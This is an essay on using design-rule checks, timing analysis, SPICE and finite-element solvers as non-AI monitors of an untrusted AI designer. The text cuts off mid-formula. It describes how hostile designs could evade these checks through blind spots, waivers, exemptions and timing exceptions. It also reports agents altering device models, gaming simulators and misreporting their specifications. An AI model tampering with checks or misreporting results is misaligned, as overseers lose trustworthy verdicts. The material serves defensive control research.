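# Simulation, design-rule checks and physics solvers as non-AI monitors of AI engineering design

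## Engineering checks as monitors of an untrusted AI designer

Before a factory makes a chip or a workshop cuts a bracket, engineers run the design through checking software. Some programs compare the drawn shapes with a list of rules, and others solve the equations of electricity or mechanics to calculate voltages, delays or stresses. None of them requires artificial intelligence, and their methods are decades old. AI agents, which are language models that write files and run tools on their own for hours at a time, now design amplifiers, chip layouts and mechanical parts. Engineers wrote the checking software to catch their colleagues' mistakes, but it can also check the work of an AI designer that may be unreliable or even hostile.

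*Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (Analog Design Bench Team, 2026) sets AI agents fifty circuit-design tasks, one of which asks for a two-stage operational amplifier with a gain of at least 60 decibels and a bandwidth of at least 200 megahertz. The agent has two hours in a closed workspace with a free circuit simulator. It picks a circuit, sizes the transistors, simulates the result and tries again. Only the finished circuit leaves the workspace. It goes to an isolated verifier, which runs on a separate machine or in a separate container, where the agent can neither read nor change it. The verifier rejects circuits that use forbidden components and passes an amplifier only if it meets all 216 electrical checks. No second AI model is involved in judging the circuit. Across all the tasks, the fifteen agent configurations passed between 8% and 78% of the time. A pass in the benchmark earns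 a score, and the team warns that it does not certify a circuit for fabrication. In a company, the same kind of verdict would send the amplifier on towards manufacture.

The steps are much the same for a mechanical part. In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, Son, Park and colleagues (2026) asked agents to design assemblies such as the tubular frame of an off-road vehicle. The frame had to stay under a stress limit and keep a buckling margin of 1.5 in a rollover. A controller program outside the agent computed the stresses in each submitted shape and compared them with the limits.

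### What each tool does

Design-rule checking measures the shapes in a chip layout against the factory's geometric limits, such as the narrowest wire or the smallest gap it can make reliably. Layout-versus-schematic checking checks whether the drawn devices and connections match the intended circuit. Electrical-rule checking searches the connections for known mistakes, such as an input that nothing drives or a low-voltage transistor on a high-voltage supply.

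Static timing analysis adds up the gate and wire delays along the paths through a digital chip and compares each total with the time the clock allows, without simulating the chip in operation. SPICE, a family of circuit simulators, computes voltages and currents from a mathematical model of each component. Finite-element analysis divides a solid part into a mesh of small elements and solves for stress, displacement, natural frequencies and buckling loads. Signoff is the final set of checks that a design must pass before manufacture.

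### Designer, monitor and protocol

Three terms from AI safety research describe this arrangement. An untrusted designer is an AI system whose designs people treat as though they might contain deliberate flaws. The label is a precaution and does not mean that anyone has found the system to be hostile. A trusted monitor is a checker that people assume is not working with the designer, though it may still make mistakes. The control protocol is the fixed procedure that determines whether each checked design is accepted, rejected, returned for revision or sent to a person.

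Suppose the amplifier goes through such a protocol. The agent submits a netlist, which is a text file of components and connections. The monitor combines it with files that the agent did not write. These include the process design kit (PDK), which is the chip factory's package of device models, rule files and cell libraries, and the testbench, which sets the inputs, loads and measurements. The monitor then simulates the amplifier at several corners, each a combination of manufacturing variation, supply voltage and temperature, and compares every result with its limit.

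The protocol needs a rule for missing results as well as bad ones, because simulations sometimes fail to converge. If it ignored missing results, a designer could pass by making the simulation fail. The Analog Design Bench Team's verifier never counts a missing value as a pass.

Cases that the software cannot settle are escalated to an engineer. For example, a design may break a rule in a way that the designer considers harmless. If the engineer agrees, they can record a waiver, which is a decision to accept that specific violation. Waivers need particular care when the designer is untrusted, because requesting one gives the designer a chance to persuade the engineer, which it cannot do with a rule checker.

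*The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (Yoshioka, 2026) describes a fuller procedure for analog chip blocks. Design agents worked through five milestones, an independent step repeated the layout checks and recomputed the headline figures from raw simulator output, and a human designer reviewed escalated issues. A language model supervised the process. The solvers were ordinary software, but an AI system ran them and acted on the results, so this monitor was only partly non-AI.

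### Two meanings of trust

A "trusted" checker can mean one that does not collude with the designer or one whose results are correct. Everyday usage conflates the two. The Siemens post *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* (EDA is electronic design automation) presents the firm's deterministic physics engines as the "ground truth" for its design agents. Determinism is a good reason to think that an engine will not collude, but it does not show that the engine is correct, because a deterministic program repeats its errors.

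An AI designer would have difficulty colluding with ordinary software. A rule checker has no aims and applies the same comparisons to every file, so a persuasive comment in the netlist does not affect the result. Anyone who doubts a result can rerun the same input on another machine or with another vendor's tool. However, people can tamper with programs, programs that read files have bugs, and a solver whose code an AI system has recently rewritten deserves some of the same suspicion as the design.

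A second AI model gives much weaker assurance. Two instances of one model could in principle coordinate, and even models that do nothing of the kind tend to be wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, put this in a formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which two checkers accept false claims, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The rate at which both accept the same false claim is then

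p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

Two checkers that miss 10% and 5% of false claims would both miss 0.5% if their errors were independent, and 5% if their errors overlapped completely. Choosing the second model from a different family helped only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the models' internal activations, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly.

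Better models may not reduce this overlap in errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more overlap among individually accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that errors grow more similar as capability rises. All three studies tested factual claims or exam-style questions, so it is unknown how far their numbers apply to the design of amplifiers and brackets. Shared error is also different from collusion. But a simulator's errors come from simplified physics and fitted constants, so there is less reason to expect them to coincide with a language model's unintended mistakes.

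The simulator can still be wrong without any collusion, as it was for one of Yoshioka's agents. The agent reported that its analog-to-digital converter reached 66.99 decibels on the main measure of signal quality, comfortably above the 60-decibel target. The figure came from a fault in extraction, the step that estimates the unwanted resistance and capacitance of the wires in a layout. Extraction had treated capacitance between neighbouring signal wires as capacitance to ground, so the simulation left out the interference between them. A corrected extraction gave 57.67 decibels, below the target.

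A flawed design that passes its check is a false acceptance. Some false acceptances come from a bad setting, and careful work can remove them. Others come from a blind spot, a class of flaws that a tool cannot report however carefully someone runs it. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in a voltage regulator that an AI agent laid out. The layout passed the design-rule check, the layout-versus-schematic check and every prescribed simulation. But its output current of 30 milliamps had to pass through ten vias, the small metal plugs that join one wiring layer to the next. The factory's published budget is 0.48 milliamps per via at 90 °C, so ten vias can carry 4.8 milliamps and the design needed at least 63 vias. The functional tests measured the output voltage but did not check the current through each via. A separate calculation revealed the problem.

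An imperfect check can still be useful. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) reports that agents met the building code 56.8% of the time without an external check and 98.6% of the time with a finite-element solver and a building-code checker in the loop. Compliance is evidence that a structure would stand only to the extent that the solver models it accurately and the code is adequate.

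### What else has to be trustworthy

A verdict depends on more than the solver's own code. Li and colleagues state that rule files, device models, extraction settings and test cases define acceptance in their benchmark. The list below is fuller.

| Component | What it supplies | How a fault in it lets a flaw pass |
|---|---|---|
| Device or material models | Equations and constants for a transistor or a grade of steel | The design performs better on the computer than in reality |
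| Rule deck | The geometric or electrical rules that a rule checker applies | A missing or loosened rule produces no violation |
| Constraint file | The clocks, the input and output delays, and the paths to ignore | The timing analyzer skips a path that is too slow |
| Testbench, or the loads and supports on a part | The conditions of the test and the quantities it measures | The test never applies the condition under which the design fails |
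| Extraction and mesh settings | The translation from drawn shapes to equations | The translation drops an effect that matters |
| The machine | The programs and files that actually run | A changed file or program alters the result |
| The report | The summary that a person or a protocol reads | The summary omits a failure or quotes a figure from another run |

A model also has a validity range, the conditions under which it has been shown to match measurement. One agent in *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* enlarged two output transistors so far that they fell outside the model's valid range and the simulator returned no answer. That failure was easy to notice, but a model used outside its range can also return a plausible number that is wrong.

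It matters who wrote each component in the table, because a designer that wrote one is partly checking itself. Reviewers for the Analog Design Bench Team caught agents trying to alter the temperature coefficients in the PDK, which would have changed the simulated physics rather than the circuit. The team responded by putting the PDK and the tests out of the agents' reach. Timing constraints raise the same issue. In *CLOSER-Bench*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose an evaluation in which agents may edit the constraints, so they include an audit for paths that no constraint covers. They have not yet run the full evaluation.

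An AI designer can also influence a mechanical check through the labels and data it submits with a part. In Son and colleagues' work, the solver runs outside the agent, and the agent never gets the evaluation files. But the agent writes the labels that tell the solver which surfaces carry load, and it supplies data such as mass properties. Of the nine designs that eventually passed every check in their longest run, three had mostly sound physics from the start and had failed only because labels or mass data were missing. These repairs show that text from the designer can turn a fail into a pass with little change to the part, though nobody suggests they were made in bad faith. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes a system in which the language model controls less. It only sets the values of a predefined geometry, and the building, meshing, solving and scoring run without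 it.

*Week 13*, a set of course notes on chip verification by Janapa Reddi and Tschand, explains that hardware teams have traditionally had different people write the design and the tests because one person's misunderstanding would otherwise appear in both. A language model that misreads a specification while designing a chip may repeat the error while writing the tests, and the faulty design will then pass them. In industry, agents already prepare data that other checks rely on. Siemens, for example, uses one to produce a chip's timing libraries over several days without an engineer's help.

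A check's reliability also depends on where it runs. Li and colleagues add their reference files and tests only after the agent has stopped, but they grade in a fresh directory of the same container the agent worked in. This is less secure than using an isolated verifier, because a program the agent had altered could still be in the container. Yoshioka found that one agent's report presented targets it had chosen after the fact as its original specification.

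### Three sources of a passing flaw

A flaw can pass the checks through honest error, when the designer makes a mistake without taking the checker into account and the tool happens not to detect it. Comparisons between a tool's predictions and measurements are evidence about this case, because they show how large the tool's errors are and under what conditions they occur. Reports of products that failed after passing their checks are also relevant.

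An agent that simulates a design, reads the score and revises the design a few hundred times keeps whatever raises the score, including changes that help only because the simulator is wrong or leaves something out. Simulator exploitation means scoring well because of such an error or omission, whether or not the agent intends to. The relevant evidence comes from the theory of optimizing against an imperfect measure and from experiments that rescore the winning designs with a better tool or on a test bench. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) warns that full access to the checking signals can produce this behaviour in agents that write chip code, and that existing benchmarks generally cannot detect it.

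The term "untrusted designer" is meant for a designer that deliberately puts flaws where it knows or guesses the tool will miss them. Miss rates from honest work are a poor guide to this case. If a tool misses one in twenty of the flaws that honest designers make, a designer that knows which ones it misses can get a flaw through every time. Only experiments in which someone instructs or trains a designer to hide a flaw test this directly. Yoshioka, Li and colleagues, and the Analog Design Bench Team all gave their agents honest tasks, so their false passes are evidence about error and optimization rather than deliberate flaws.

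An investigator can seldom tell from the finished design which of the three produced it. The regulator with ten vias was probably an honest mistake, but an agent that wanted the part to wear out early could have drawn the same layout. To tell the cases apart, they would need the agent's working logs or a pattern across many designs.

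## What layout rules and timing analysis establish

A circuit simulation shows how a design behaves under the conditions someone chose to simulate. Rule checkers and static timing analyzers work from a fixed list of requirements and test every place in the design where one applies. In a layout with a billion pairs of neighbouring wires, a design-rule checker compares every gap with the minimum. This is valuable when the designer is untrusted, because placing a forbidden gap in an obscure part of the chip doesn't make it harder to detect. Barring a bug in the tool, these checks miss a flaw only if the list doesn't cover it or if the files and settings that define the list are wrong.

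### Design-rule checking

A chip layout is a stack of flat drawings made of polygons, one drawing for each layer of material. The rule deck is a program that checks those polygons against the factory's geometric rules. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (2026) explains that the violations a run reports depend on the layout, the deck and the checker's configuration. According to Siemens' *Design rule checking in today's integrated circuit design environment* (2025), a full signoff deck holds millions of checks and takes hours or days to run. Siemens also offers a run that takes minutes and covers only common problems. This quick run is enough for a designer who is still drafting, but a control protocol needs the full deck.

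SkyWater PDK's *Periphery Rules*, the public rules for a 130-nanometre chip process, contain typical examples of layout rules. Wires on the lowest metal layer must be at least 0.140 micrometres wide, because a narrower wire might break, and at least 0.140 micrometres apart, because closer wires might merge. Enclosure rules compare two layers. The contact that joins this metal to the layer below must normally lie at least 0.030 micrometres inside the metal, so that a slight misalignment does not uncover part of the contact. Density rules apply to areas rather than single shapes, because the factory polishes each layer flat and uneven coverage leaves bumps and hollows. The checker moves a window 700 micrometres square across the chip in steps of 70 micrometres, and the recommended pattern density is at least 70% in every position.

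The checker tests these rules with a small set of operations on polygons. KLayout's *Design Rule Checks (DRC) Basics*, part of the manual for a free layout editor, shows a deck of a few lines. The deck computes a transistor's gate as the overlap between the polysilicon layer and the active silicon layer, because the gate isn't drawn as a separate shape. It then reports any gate narrower than 0.3 micrometres. A width check looks for facing edges of one polygon that are too close together, and a spacing check does the same across the gap between polygons. According to KLayout's *DRC Runsets*, these checks report each violation as a pair of edges, which shows the engineer where the problem is.

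Growing and shrinking shapes is another way to find narrow gaps. *Photonics design tool for advanced CMOS nodes* (2015) describes the method for a layer with a minimum gap of 2d. The program grows every shape by d, so shapes that are too close merge, and then shrinks everything by d. Wide gaps reopen but narrow ones stay closed, so comparing the layer before and after reveals every gap that was too small. The program checks enclosure in a similar way, by shrinking the metal by 0.030 micrometres and subtracting it from the contacts. Any piece of contact that remains is a violation.

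Antenna rules also depend on which shapes connect to each other. Silvaco's *Antenna Rule Checks in Savage* explains that metal collects electric charge while the factory etches it with plasma. If the metal is already connected to a transistor's gate, the charge can damage the thin oxide under the gate. GF180MCU PDK's *Antenna Ratio Rules* therefore limit the side-wall area of the metal on each layer to 400 times the area of the gate oxide, or 80 square micrometres for a gate of 0.2 square micrometres. The lowest metal is 0.54 micrometres thick, so a narrow wire reaches that limit at a length of about 74 micrometres (2 × 74 × 0.54 ≈ 80). The designer can add a diode to drain the charge, or move the wire to a higher metal layer close to the gate, so that most of the lower metal is not yet connected to the gate when the factory etches it.

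### Electrical-rule checking

Most electrical-rule checkers do not solve the circuit's equations, so they can cover designs far too large for SPICE. Yan (2019) makes this argument in *The Importance of Advanced ERC in Circuit Design*, written for Mentor, which sells such a checker. Yan adds that a simulation exposes a subtle fault only if it is set up precisely, whereas a rule applies everywhere without that set-up.

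A missing well tie is one of the easiest mistakes to detect. A well is a region of doped silicon that holds one type of transistor, and it needs a metal connection, called a tie, to a fixed voltage. Without a tie, the well's voltage can drift and may trigger latch-up, in which an unintended path through the silicon shorts the supply to ground. SkyWater PDK includes a rule that every n-type well must contain a contacted tie, and another that reports wires with no path to a transistor or a pin.

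Floating inputs are harder to find, because an input can have a wire attached and still have nothing driving it. In Yan's example, a buffer with an enable pin electrically disconnects its output when the enable signal is off, so the gates after it have no definite input voltage. The checker has to try different combinations of voltages at the circuit's pins to find this fault.

Overvoltage checks trace the supply voltages through the circuit. If one part of a chip runs at 3.3 volts and another at 1.8 volts, a signal that passes between them needs a level shifter, a small circuit that converts one voltage to the other. Tech Design Forum's *Reliability verification simplified for multi-power domain designs* describes checks for these level shifters and for transistors whose gate voltage differs too much from the voltage at their other terminals. Older checkers treated each transistor as permanently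 on or off when they traced a voltage, which produced many false alarms. According to Yan, newer ones turn each transistor on or off according to its gate voltage. They can also estimate the resistance between two pins and report an accidental short, such as a path of less than 100 ohms where the design allows none.

Checks on circuit boards depend mostly on labels. In KiCad, a free program for designing boards, every component pin has a type, such as input, output or power input. A table sets which types may connect, so connecting two outputs produces an error. An input that nothing drives also produces an error. The manual warns that the check "cannot detect all errors" and that its quality depends on how carefully someone assigned the pin types.

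In *A Love Letter to... KiCAD ERC*, Redero, an electronics engineer, counted the pin types in the program's standard library. About 53% of the roughly 534,000 pins were "bidirectional" and only 2% were "output". A bidirectional pin counts as a valid driver and may connect to almost anything, so the check can flag few errors involving one. Redero had twice manufactured boards with the transmit and receive lines of a serial connection swapped. If the library had declared the transmit pins as outputs, the checker would have reported two outputs joined together. On another board, a single supply line was mistakenly given two labels, "VDD_3V3" and "VDD-3V3", which left a microprocessor without power. The power-pin rule can catch that mistake.

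The designer can also suppress an error by adding a declaration to the design. KiCad has a symbol that declares a wire to be a source of power, for designs where power comes in through a connector. Redero gives an example in which the symbol removes the error even though nothing feeds the power line. When the designer is untrusted, someone else should confirm every such declaration.

### Comparing the layout with the schematic

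To compare a layout with its schematic, the software first reconstructs a circuit from the drawn shapes. KLayout's *LVS Introduction* demonstrates this with a two-transistor inverter. The script finds each gate where polysilicon crosses active silicon, and takes the active silicon on either side as the transistor's other two terminals. It distinguishes the two types of transistor by whether they lie inside a well. It then follows contacts, metal and vias to work out which terminals connect. The resulting netlist contains the two transistors, 1.5 and 0.9 micrometres wide, and the program matches it against the schematic's netlist.

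A match between layout and schematic covers devices, sizes and connections but not performance. Sabancı University's *Introduction to VLSI Design* (1998) says a successful comparison "only guarantees topological match". If the schematic contains an amplifier that oscillates, a matching layout will contain it too. So when one agent produces both the schematic and the layout, a match shows only that the agent was consistent. The monitor should compare the layout with a stored copy of a schematic that has already passed its own checks, rather than one that arrives with the layout.

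The script also contains assumptions. KLayout's introductory version treats all n-type wells as one electrical node, even if they do not touch. According to the manual, this is wrong for separate wells, and a later version corrects it by tracing each well through its own tie. With the simpler script, a well without a tie could pass because the script assumes it is connected.

### Static timing analysis

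A digital chip stores bits in registers, which copy their inputs to their outputs at each tick of a clock. Between ticks, signals travel from one register through logic gates to the next. A signal must arrive early enough to be steady for a short setup time before the next tick and stay steady for a short hold time after it, or the register may capture the wrong value.

The analyzer represents the chip as a timing graph, in which each node is a pin and each edge is the delay through a gate or along a wire. Gate delays come from the cell library, which tabulates the delay of each type of gate for different output loads and input transition speeds. The library also lists the setup and hold times of the registers, and each corner has its own version of the library. *CAD-Base* (Basu, Saeed and colleagues, 2019) lists the gate-level netlist and this library as the analyzer's inputs. A signoff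 run also needs the wire delays from extraction and the constraint file.

Starting at the register outputs, the analyzer calculates the latest time at which a signal can reach each pin. If a(v) is the arrival time at pin v and d(u,v) is the delay from pin u to pin v, then

a(v) = max over all u that feed v of [a(u) + d(u,v)].

Slack is the time by which a signal beats its deadline. A negative value is a violation. For a path between two registers on the same clock, with the clock reaching both at the same moment,

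setup slack = clock period − setup time − register delay − logic delay.

Suppose a path has a clock period of 1.00 nanoseconds, a register delay of 0.10, a logic delay of 0.78 and a setup time of 0.05. The slack is 1.00 − 0.05 − 0.10 − 0.78 = 0.07 nanoseconds, so the path passes. If the logic is 10% slower, its delay rises to 0.858 nanoseconds and the slack falls to −0.008, which means the signal arrives 8 picoseconds late. The slack reaches zero when the logic is about 9% slower than calculated, so the pass is reliable only if the delay estimate is accurate to within that margin.

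Hold checks use the earliest possible arrival instead of the latest:

hold slack = shortest register delay + shortest logic delay − hold time − clock skew.

Clock skew here is how much later the clock tick reaches the receiving register than the sending one. If two registers connect directly, with a register delay of 0.10 nanoseconds and a hold time of 0.04, the hold slack is 0.06 without skew. A skew of 0.08 reduces it to −0.02. The hold formula does not include the clock period, so slowing the clock cannot fix a hold failure, though it can fix a setup failure.

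Timing analysis needs no test inputs because it assumes that any path might carry a change and uses the worst delay. To cover a block with 64 inputs by simulation, an engineer would have to try 2⁶⁴ input patterns, and more if the block has memory. The timing graph also removes the need to list paths one by one. Thirty stages in a row, each with two alternative routes, contain more than a billion paths but only sixty delays, and the analyzer accounts for every path by keeping the latest arrival time at each stage. The results are pessimistic because some of the slow paths can never carry a signal in operation, so engineers tell the analyzer to ignore those paths.

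### What a clean result guarantees

| Check | What a clean result establishes | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Design rules | No shape breaks any rule that the run applied | The rule deck, its switches and its list of exemptions |
| Electrical rules | No connection matches a listed mistake under the stated voltages | Pin types, supply voltages and operating modes |
| Layout versus schematic | The layout has the same devices, sizes and connections as the schematic | The schematic, and the script that recognises devices and connections |
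| Static timing | Every constrained path meets setup and hold at the corners analyzed | The netlist, wire delays, cell library and constraint file |

If everything in the right-hand column is sound, these guarantees hold whether the designer is honest or hostile, and they don't depend on how likely a mistake is. That makes them stronger than a miss rate measured on ordinary designs, although they are less informative about whether the chip will work.

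### Function and intent

A chip can pass all four checks and still do the wrong thing. For example, AI-made photonic layouts can pass the design rules but miss their performance targets. A flaw can also be deliberate, such as a hardware Trojan, which Basu and colleagues describe as a stealthy, malicious modification that a rare condition activates. If the extra gates obey every spacing rule, appear in both the schematic and the layout, and meet timing, the checks will not flag them.

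The usual remedy is to compare the design with an independent statement of what it should do. Formal equivalence checking proves that a gate-level netlist computes the same function as a higher-level description. Basu and colleagues note that it can expose changes that a malicious synthesis tool makes when it turns the description into gates. It does not detect flaws that were already in the description, so engineers look for those by writing properties such as "this key never reaches an output pin" and using formal verification to prove them for all inputs. The proofs need a great deal of memory, and the tools cannot handle the largest chips in one piece.

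Someone also has to think of the right properties. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Security Vulnerabilities Difficult To Detect In Verification Flow*, Mike Borza of Synopsys says that chip teams usually list intended behaviours and give much less attention to what a chip must not do. David Landoll of Siemens EDA adds that designers and testers often work from their own readings of a vague specification. He says that if the hostile party runs the check, "then all hope is lost", and that having two people check each other's work would help but would double the cost. With an AI designer, much of this separation between designer and checker costs little, because a protocol can run the checks on an isolated verifier, but writing the specification and the properties independently remains expensive.

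Reused blocks are easier to compare. Chips contain many finished blocks that later steps should not change, but Khalaf reports in *Securing your silicon* that automated tools sometimes add or delete shapes inside them. The altered block usually still passes the design rules. Khalaf's employer, Siemens, sells a checker that compares every copy of a block with its original. The same comparison would show whether an AI designer had changed anything outside the part of the chip it was asked to work on.

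### Flaws outside the rule deck

Some layouts obey every basic rule and still fail in manufacture. Light bends around the fine features of a mask, so certain combinations of legal shapes print badly. These "hotspots" are hard to describe with a width or spacing rule. Siemens explains that factories instead supply libraries of problem shapes, which the checker searches for in the layout. This catches known hotspots, but a new one has to cause a problem before anyone can add it to the library.

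Other conditions appear in the factory's manual but not in the deck. SkyWater PDK marks some rules, including its entry on electromigration, as guidelines that the design-rule check does not test. Electromigration is the gradual movement of metal under a heavy current, which can eventually break a wire or a via. The voltage regulator with ten vias had a problem of this kind. The remedy is to list every rule in the manual that the deck omits and assign each one to another tool or to a person.

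The manual also contains exemptions. SkyWater's rules reduce the required enclosure from 0.030 to 0.005 micrometres for a few cells identified by name, and they exempt wires with certain text labels from the floating-wire rule. These exemptions have good engineering reasons, but whoever draws the layout also chooses the names and labels, so an untrusted designer has some influence over which rules apply. A protocol can deal with this by reporting every exemption that a run used and rejecting any that an engineer did not approve in advance.

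Translating the manual into code is another source of error. In the open deck from foss-eda-tools, the rule that a deep n-type well must be at least 3.0 micrometres wide is one line in a group of checks that a single switch turns on or off. With the switch off, the run would report no violations from that group. The checker's measuring options can also hide violations. By default, KLayout does not measure a distance through an intervening shape. Its manual on decks shows a case where overlapping shapes on one layer block the measurement and hide a real spacing violation unless the deck sets a different option.

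Factories look for such errors by running the deck on test patterns with known answers. If the minimum gap is 0.140 micrometres, two wires 0.135 micrometres apart should fail and two wires 0.140 micrometres apart should pass. An early patent, *Method for verifying design rule checking software*, describes a way to automate this with shapes that should pass and shapes that should fail, and states that it cuts the work from days to under an hour. Both types are necessary because legal shapes alone would not expose a deck that reports nothing, and illegal shapes alone would not expose one that rejects everything.

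Simple patterns do not test every way that rules interact. Abdelmeged, Balagowni and colleagues (2022), in *Robust qualification flows for DRC decks using high coverage synthetic layout generation*, argue that patterns written by hand or carried over from an older process leave gaps in the testing of advanced decks. They generate many random layouts under guiding rules, some clean and some with deliberate violations. Testing can also reveal contradictions between rules. EEJournal (2014) describes a program that creates tests from each rule and reports any test that one rule allows and another forbids.

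These tests matter more when AI also writes the deck. *DRC-Coder* (2024) describes agents that write checking code from the text and diagrams in a factory's rule documents. The finished checker is ordinary software, but an AI system decided what it measures, so it can share a misreading with the chip's designer, just as AI-written tests can. Test patterns from an independent source would address this. They can also be used to test the installed checker during routine use, with a protocol that includes a layout with known violations in each batch and stops if the checker reports none.

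### Waived violations

Engineers sometimes have good reasons to accept a violation. KLayout's examples are rules for a manufacturing option that the chip does not use and rules that the factory only recommends. KLayout also warns that a chip with violations may be impossible to manufacture, may even contaminate the production line, and is usually rejected. There is no formal process for waiving a violation, and manufacturers typically just ask the customer to confirm the waivers.

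The software that stores waivers can misapply them. KLayout carries a waiver over to the next run if the shape, the rule and the cell name are the same. If someone renames a cell, the waiver may disappear or, in the worst case, attach to the wrong cell. KLayout's manual therefore recommends adding waivers late in a project, when names have settled. An untrusted designer may be able to rename cells at any time, so a name is a weak way to identify what the engineer approved.

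Board tools make it even easier to silence a warning. A KiCad user can exclude one violation, with or without a comment, or ignore every violation of one type. KiCad saves both choices and hides excluded violations unless the user chooses to show them. Redero found leftover warnings in designs under review, and others that the designers had waived without good reason.

In a waiver audit, the auditor first reruns the checks on the final design with no waivers and with the monitor's own settings. The auditor then matches each violation to a record that gives its exact location, the reason for accepting it and the engineer who approved it. Unmatched violations go back to the designer. The auditor should also list disabled checks, since these leave no violations to review. The auditor cannot tell from this process whether the engineer was right to approve a waiver.

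### Paths declared irrelevant

Timing exceptions are the counterpart of waivers in timing analysis, but they are harder to notice because an exception in the constraint file keeps a violation from being reported, whereas a waiver is applied after the report. Two common kinds are false-path declarations, which make the analyzer skip a path because it never carries a signal that matters, and multicycle declarations, which give a signal more than one clock period to arrive.

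In the worked example, the path with 10% slower logic failed by 0.008 nanoseconds. If a line in the constraint file allows that path two clock periods, the deadline moves 1.00 nanosecond later and the slack becomes 0.992 nanoseconds. The circuit has not changed, so if the receiving register actually reads the signal after one period, it will still sometimes read the wrong value. One such line with a broad name pattern can cover thousands of paths.

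Timing analysis can also miss a path because nobody constrained it. If a register has no clock definition, the analyzer has no deadline to compare with the arrival time, so it reports no violation for that path. Timing tools can list these unconstrained endpoints separately, and Zhou and colleagues propose an audit that does this for agents that edit constraints.

Constraint verification checks whether the declared timing exceptions are correct. For a false path, a formal tool searches for an input that would send a change along the whole path. The declaration is wrong if the tool finds one and safe if it proves that none exists. For a multicycle path, the tool tries to prove that the receiving register ignores its input until the extra time has passed. Some exceptions depend on facts outside the chip, such as a setting that software makes once at start-up and never changes. No tool can prove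 those from the netlist, so an engineer has to confirm them. The simplest protection is to keep the constraint file out of the AI designer's control and to treat each requested exception as a waiver.

### Crossings between unrelated clocks

Large chips use several clocks, and some of them have no fixed timing relationship to each other. A signal that leaves a register on one clock can reach a register on another at any moment, including just as the second clock ticks. No choice of delay prevents this, so there is no meaningful slack to calculate. Engineers normally tell the analyzer to ignore such crossings, so a clean timing report does not cover them.

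If the signal changes at the wrong moment, the receiving register can become metastable, which means that its output hovers between 0 and 1 for an unpredictable time. Designers usually add a synchronizer, typically two registers in a row, so that the signal has time to settle before anything uses it. The average time between failures is approximately

e^(t/τ) / (T_w × f_clock × f_data),

where t is the settling time, τ and T_w are properties of the register, f_clock is the frequency of the receiving clock, and f_data is the rate at which the signal changes. Suppose that τ and T_w are both 20 picoseconds, the clock runs at 1 gigahertz and the signal changes 100 million times a second. With 0.3 nanoseconds to settle, the crossing fails about every 1.6 seconds. With 0.9 nanoseconds, it fails about once in 550,000 years.

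A missing synchronizer may cause rare, irregular faults that an ordinary logic simulation would not reproduce, because it treats every signal as a clean 0 or 1. Clock-crossing checkers search the netlist for every path between unrelated clocks and report those without a recognised synchronizer. They also look for groups of bits that cross separately, since some bits may arrive one tick before the others and briefly form a wrong number. The search covers every crossing only if the constraint file correctly states which clocks are unrelated. A custom synchronizer that the checker does not recognise needs a formal proof or an engineer's review.

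### Errors in the cell library

Every slack value depends on the delays in the cell library. Basu and colleagues point out that a change to one gate's timing data can make the analyzer misidentify the slowest path, so that the chip violates timing in use. An accidental error can have the same effect. Because a chip may use a common gate millions of times, one wrong entry can distort the calculated delays on a large share of its paths.

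Engineers can catch some mistakes by inspecting the tables. A gate should normally take longer to drive a heavier load and be slower at the slow corner than at the fast one. A stronger test simulates a sample of gates in SPICE and compares the delays with the library's entries. Someone other than the library's author should choose the sample, particularly when an AI agent characterized the cells, as one does at Siemens. The comparison can expose a bad table or a faulty measurement, but it usually relies on the same transistor models that produced the library. If those models are wrong, the two sets of delays can match even though the finished chip's delays are different.

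## What circuit simulation and finite-element analysis establish

SPICE simulates an amplifier or a voltage regulator with the same transistor models used to calculate a cell library's delays. Unlike a rule checker, SPICE and finite-element programs return a number for one set of conditions, such as a stress of 96 megapascals, and the control protocol compares it with a limit. The reliability of a pass depends on how accurate that number is and which conditions were chosen.

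### How SPICE solves a circuit

*The SPICE Circuit Simulator*, a guide by Vladimirescu, Zhang and colleagues to an early Berkeley version, lists three kinds of analysis. A DC analysis finds the steady voltages, a transient analysis calculates how they change over time, and an AC analysis calculates the response to small signals. All three start from Kirchhoff's current law, which states that the currents flowing into any junction of wires add up to zero. The program writes one such equation for each junction, with the voltages as unknowns, and adds an unknown current for each voltage source.

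If the circuit contains only resistors and sources, these equations are linear and the program can solve them in one pass. Diodes and transistors make them nonlinear. Suppose a 1-volt source feeds a diode through a 1,000-ohm resistor, and the diode's current at voltage V is 10⁻¹⁴(e^(V/0.025) − 1) amperes. The equation for the junction between them is

(V − 1)/1000 + 10⁻¹⁴(e^(V/0.025) − 1) = 0.

SPICE solves the diode circuit with Newton's method. It starts from a guessed voltage, replaces the diode's curve with the tangent line there, solves the resulting linear equation and repeats from the new voltage. Starting at 0.6 volts, it obtains 0.6117, then 0.6098, then 0.6097. It stops when the change between steps falls below a tolerance, commonly 0.1% of the voltage plus a microvolt, so here it accepts the third result.

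A poor first guess slows the process. If the guess is 0 volts, the first tangent leads to 1 volt, where the diode equation gives a current of about 2,350 amperes. Each of the next steps lowers the voltage by only about 0.025 volts. Simulators therefore limit how far a diode's voltage may move in one step. Some simulations still do not converge, and users often respond by loosening the tolerances. A monitor should set the tolerances itself, because a loose tolerance can make the program accept a voltage far from the solution.

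When SPICE converges, it has found a set of voltages at which the currents balance, but a circuit can have more than one such set. Many voltage references have a second stable state in which almost no current flows. SPICE may find the working state even though the real circuit would stay off at power-up. The monitor can test for this by simulating the supply rising from zero.

For a transient analysis, SPICE divides time into short steps. The current into a capacitor C is C × dV/dt, and the simplest method, backward Euler, replaces this with

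C × (V_new − V_old)/h,

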